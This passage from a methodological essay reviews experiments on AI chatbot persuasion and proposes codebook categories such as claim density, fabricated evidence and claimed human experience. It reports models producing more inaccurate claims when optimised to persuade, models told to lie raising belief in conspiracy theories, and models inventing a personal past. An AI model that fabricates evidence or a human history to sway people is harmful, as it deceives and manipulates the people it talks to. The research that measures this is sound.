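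In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested an information-tailored and a values-tailored chatbot on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Both versions reduced belief compared with a control conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was incorrect, which fits the emphasis on facts. The study found no significant difference between the two versions, but this doesn't contradict that emphasis, because both fact-checked the participant's claims and differed in how they presented the evidence.

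### Eight strategies and a count of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared named strategies with a simple quantity, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about political issues drawn from a set of 707. The models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each received one of eight instructions at random:

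- Information: present plenty of facts and evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- Norms: show that other people agree.
- Moral reframing: connect the position with the listener's own values.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views before arguing.
- Debate: use rhetorical devices from the British Parliament.
- Mixed: choose freely among the other strategies.
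- None: just be as persuasive as possible.

The information strategy moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the instruction that named no strategy. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which both have a good record among human campaigners, were less effective than naming no strategy.

GPT-4o then counted 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all their experimental conditions, and 75% when they include only models trained for conversation by their developers. These percentages describe differences between average effects, so a count of claims may predict much less well whether a particular person changes their mind.

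The researchers randomised the instructions but not the claims the model made. A model told to use facts may also write more, sound more expert or choose better arguments, and any of these could explain some of the persuasion. Still, the number of claims rose along with persuasion when the researchers changed the training as well as the instructions, so it is a more credible explanation than it would be if the correlation came from a single set of prompts.

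Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the average conversation had 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

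The evidence for GPT-4o's claim counts is good but narrow. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average correlated with GPT-4o's count at 0.87. Correlation is a weaker test than agreement, since a coder who always counted twice as many claims would still correlate perfectly. The researchers also picked messages spread evenly from no claims to ten, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with typical messages. GPT-4o had written all 198 messages, so nobody checked whether it counts equally well in text by Llama or Grok.

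### The same count for debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Current AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly.

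In a second round, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching, and the researchers also tested an AI that had to write at human length and speed. This AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a group's average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were.

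The second round suggests that counting claims misses something. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made 12 and did no better. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI 4.2 points. If equal proportional increases add equal amounts, going from 4.6 to 12 should have given it a lead of about 3.6 points over the debaters. The actual difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by explaining why they mattered.

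*Just the Facts* supports the same conclusion. The brief chatbot made 8.5 fewer claims per conversation than the usual one. At the political experiments' rate of 0.3 points per claim, its effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller, but the estimate was 2.7 points larger (95% interval −1.5 to 6.9). The topics and the rules for counting claims differed, so that rate may not apply to conspiracy theories. Extra claims may also matter less once someone has heard the few that answer their own reasons for believing.

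### What to add for a nonhuman persuader

These studies and the earlier cases suggest six additions to a codebook. Only three are categories in the usual sense.

| Addition | Kind | What a coder could record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim density | Quantity | Checkable claims and words, for each message and conversation |
| Fabricated evidence | New category, for single claims | Whether outside records support the claim, contradict it or leave it open, and whether any cited source exists |
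| Adaptation across turns | New category, for pairs of turns | Whether a reply answers the reason the user has just given |
| Apparent neutrality | Fact about the setting | What users learn about the chatbot's goal, and how impartial they think it is |
| Claimed human experience | New category, for single messages | Any first-person claim to a body, job, family or past |
| Repetition across conversations | Fact about the setting | Model, version and prompt, and the share of conversations containing the same claim |

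Claim density depends on what a coder counts as one claim. The extraction prompt in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) excludes common knowledge and requires each claim to make sense on its own. In the dentist reply at the start, the number of free appointments, the reminder about January and what most patients say are three checkable claims. The advice to have regular check-ups is a fourth unless the coder considers it common knowledge. Counts also go out of date. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message with the persuasion prompt from the 2025 political experiments, up from 0.70 in those experiments, and suggests that the newer model is the most likely reason.

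"Density" can also mislead, because the political experiments used the term for the total number of claims per conversation. The slowed-down AI made roughly 3.4 claims per 100 words, compared with 1.9 for the unrestricted one, so it was denser by that measure but less persuasive. The brief DebunkBot was also denser than the longer version, with 3.0 claims per 100 words compared with 2.1, and was no less persuasive. Recording the number of claims and words separately lets readers calculate either measure.

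Coders can establish that a claim is false more easily than that a model invented it, so the codebook should define "fabricated evidence" by whether a claim conflicts with the record, not by intent. The bookshop study could apply this definition because it had a catalogue to check claims against. In politics, coders need time and search tools to check claims, and many will remain unresolved.

It's uncertain how much fabrication adds to persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to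 use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories. The results may differ because both sides of an ordinary policy dispute can find true facts to support them, while someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory soon runs out of them.

A coder can't judge whether a reply adapts to the user across turns without seeing the user's previous message, and even then a general reply may seem to fit. Researchers could check this by showing coders the reply after its real prompt and after another user's message on the same topic. If coders can't tell which prompt is real, the reply wasn't adapted in any useful sense.

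The evidence is mixed on how much it matters to respond to a person's own reasons. In the political experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In *Just the Facts*, a single message kept about 79% of the dialogue's effect, but that message already responded to the reasons the participant had written down. Tailoring to a person's profile seems to do much less, adding under half a point in the political experiments. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that GPT-4's profile-based texts did no better than a neutral text. A coder should therefore look for answers to the user's stated reasons rather than mentions of their age or politics.

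The same message can come from a chatbot that users think is impartial or from one they know is campaigning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing the intent to persuade makes a chatbot less persuasive, whereas a similar warning made no detectable difference to DebunkBot's persuasiveness. The two results are compatible because the DebunkBot comparison would probably have missed a modest reduction. Researchers who publish transcripts should include the introduction that participants saw, because coders can't reconstruct it from the messages.

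Claims of human experience should be the easiest addition to code. When a model writes that it has treated bad backs or raised children, the coder knows the claim is false without looking anything up. The storytelling instruction in the political experiments asked for personal experiences, which human canvassers can share honestly but a model can't, unless it tells someone else's story. Coders should mark those borrowed stories separately and note whether the user knew the speaker was an AI and whether the user had asked it to play a character. None of these studies tested whether an invented past makes a chatbot more persuasive.

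One short prompt produced all 1.4 million words that DebunkBot wrote. A reader of one transcript can't tell whether a claim appeared only in that conversation or reached thousands of people. Searching for identical sentences won't help much, because 30,314 of the 30,662 claims extracted in the first *Just the Facts* experiment had different wording. Coders would have to group claims by meaning. Repetition matters partly because it spreads errors. It can also create a false impression of independent confirmation if friends compare their chatbots' answers without realising that one model wrote them all.

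### The objection that people do this too

Skilled human persuaders do most of these things. Debaters cite many facts, and con artists invent evidence or a sympathetic past. Good canvassers respond to what people tell them, and lobbyists sometimes pose as neutral experts. A political party can have thousands of volunteers reading from one script. On this view, the six additions describe persuasion on a larger scale, and a separate list for machines is unnecessary.

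The contest with the debaters supports much of this objection. The number of claims correlated with persuasiveness as strongly among human groups as among AI ones, and an AI that wrote at human length and speed persuaded about as well as an expert. If the models had relied on some technique unavailable to people, slowing them down shouldn't have removed their whole advantage.

A list of categories can't record differences of degree. A debater who makes five claims and a model that makes 37 would both receive the label "evidence-based persuasion". Yet the difference mattered in practice, since none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. The number of claims may also affect whether listeners can check them, since nobody can look up 37 claims during a short chat. Participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of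 claims that were inaccurate. That figure covers human and AI partners together, so it doesn't show that the number of claims was the cause.

People and models also differ by more than degree when they claim human experience. A canvasser who says "I lost my job too" may be telling the truth, and a coder would need to investigate, whereas the same sentence from a model is always false. Scripted volunteers also differ from a single model because a volunteer who doubts a line can drop it or tell a supervisor. A model may also refuse, however, and Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

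The objection is therefore a good reason to apply the additions to human transcripts too. The debater study would be a good place to start, because people and models argued for the same ten policies before the same kind of audience. Without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each transcript, coders could count claims, check evidence and mark replies that answer the listener's last point. That might also show what the debaters did with their five claims that the slowed-down AI did not do with its twelve.
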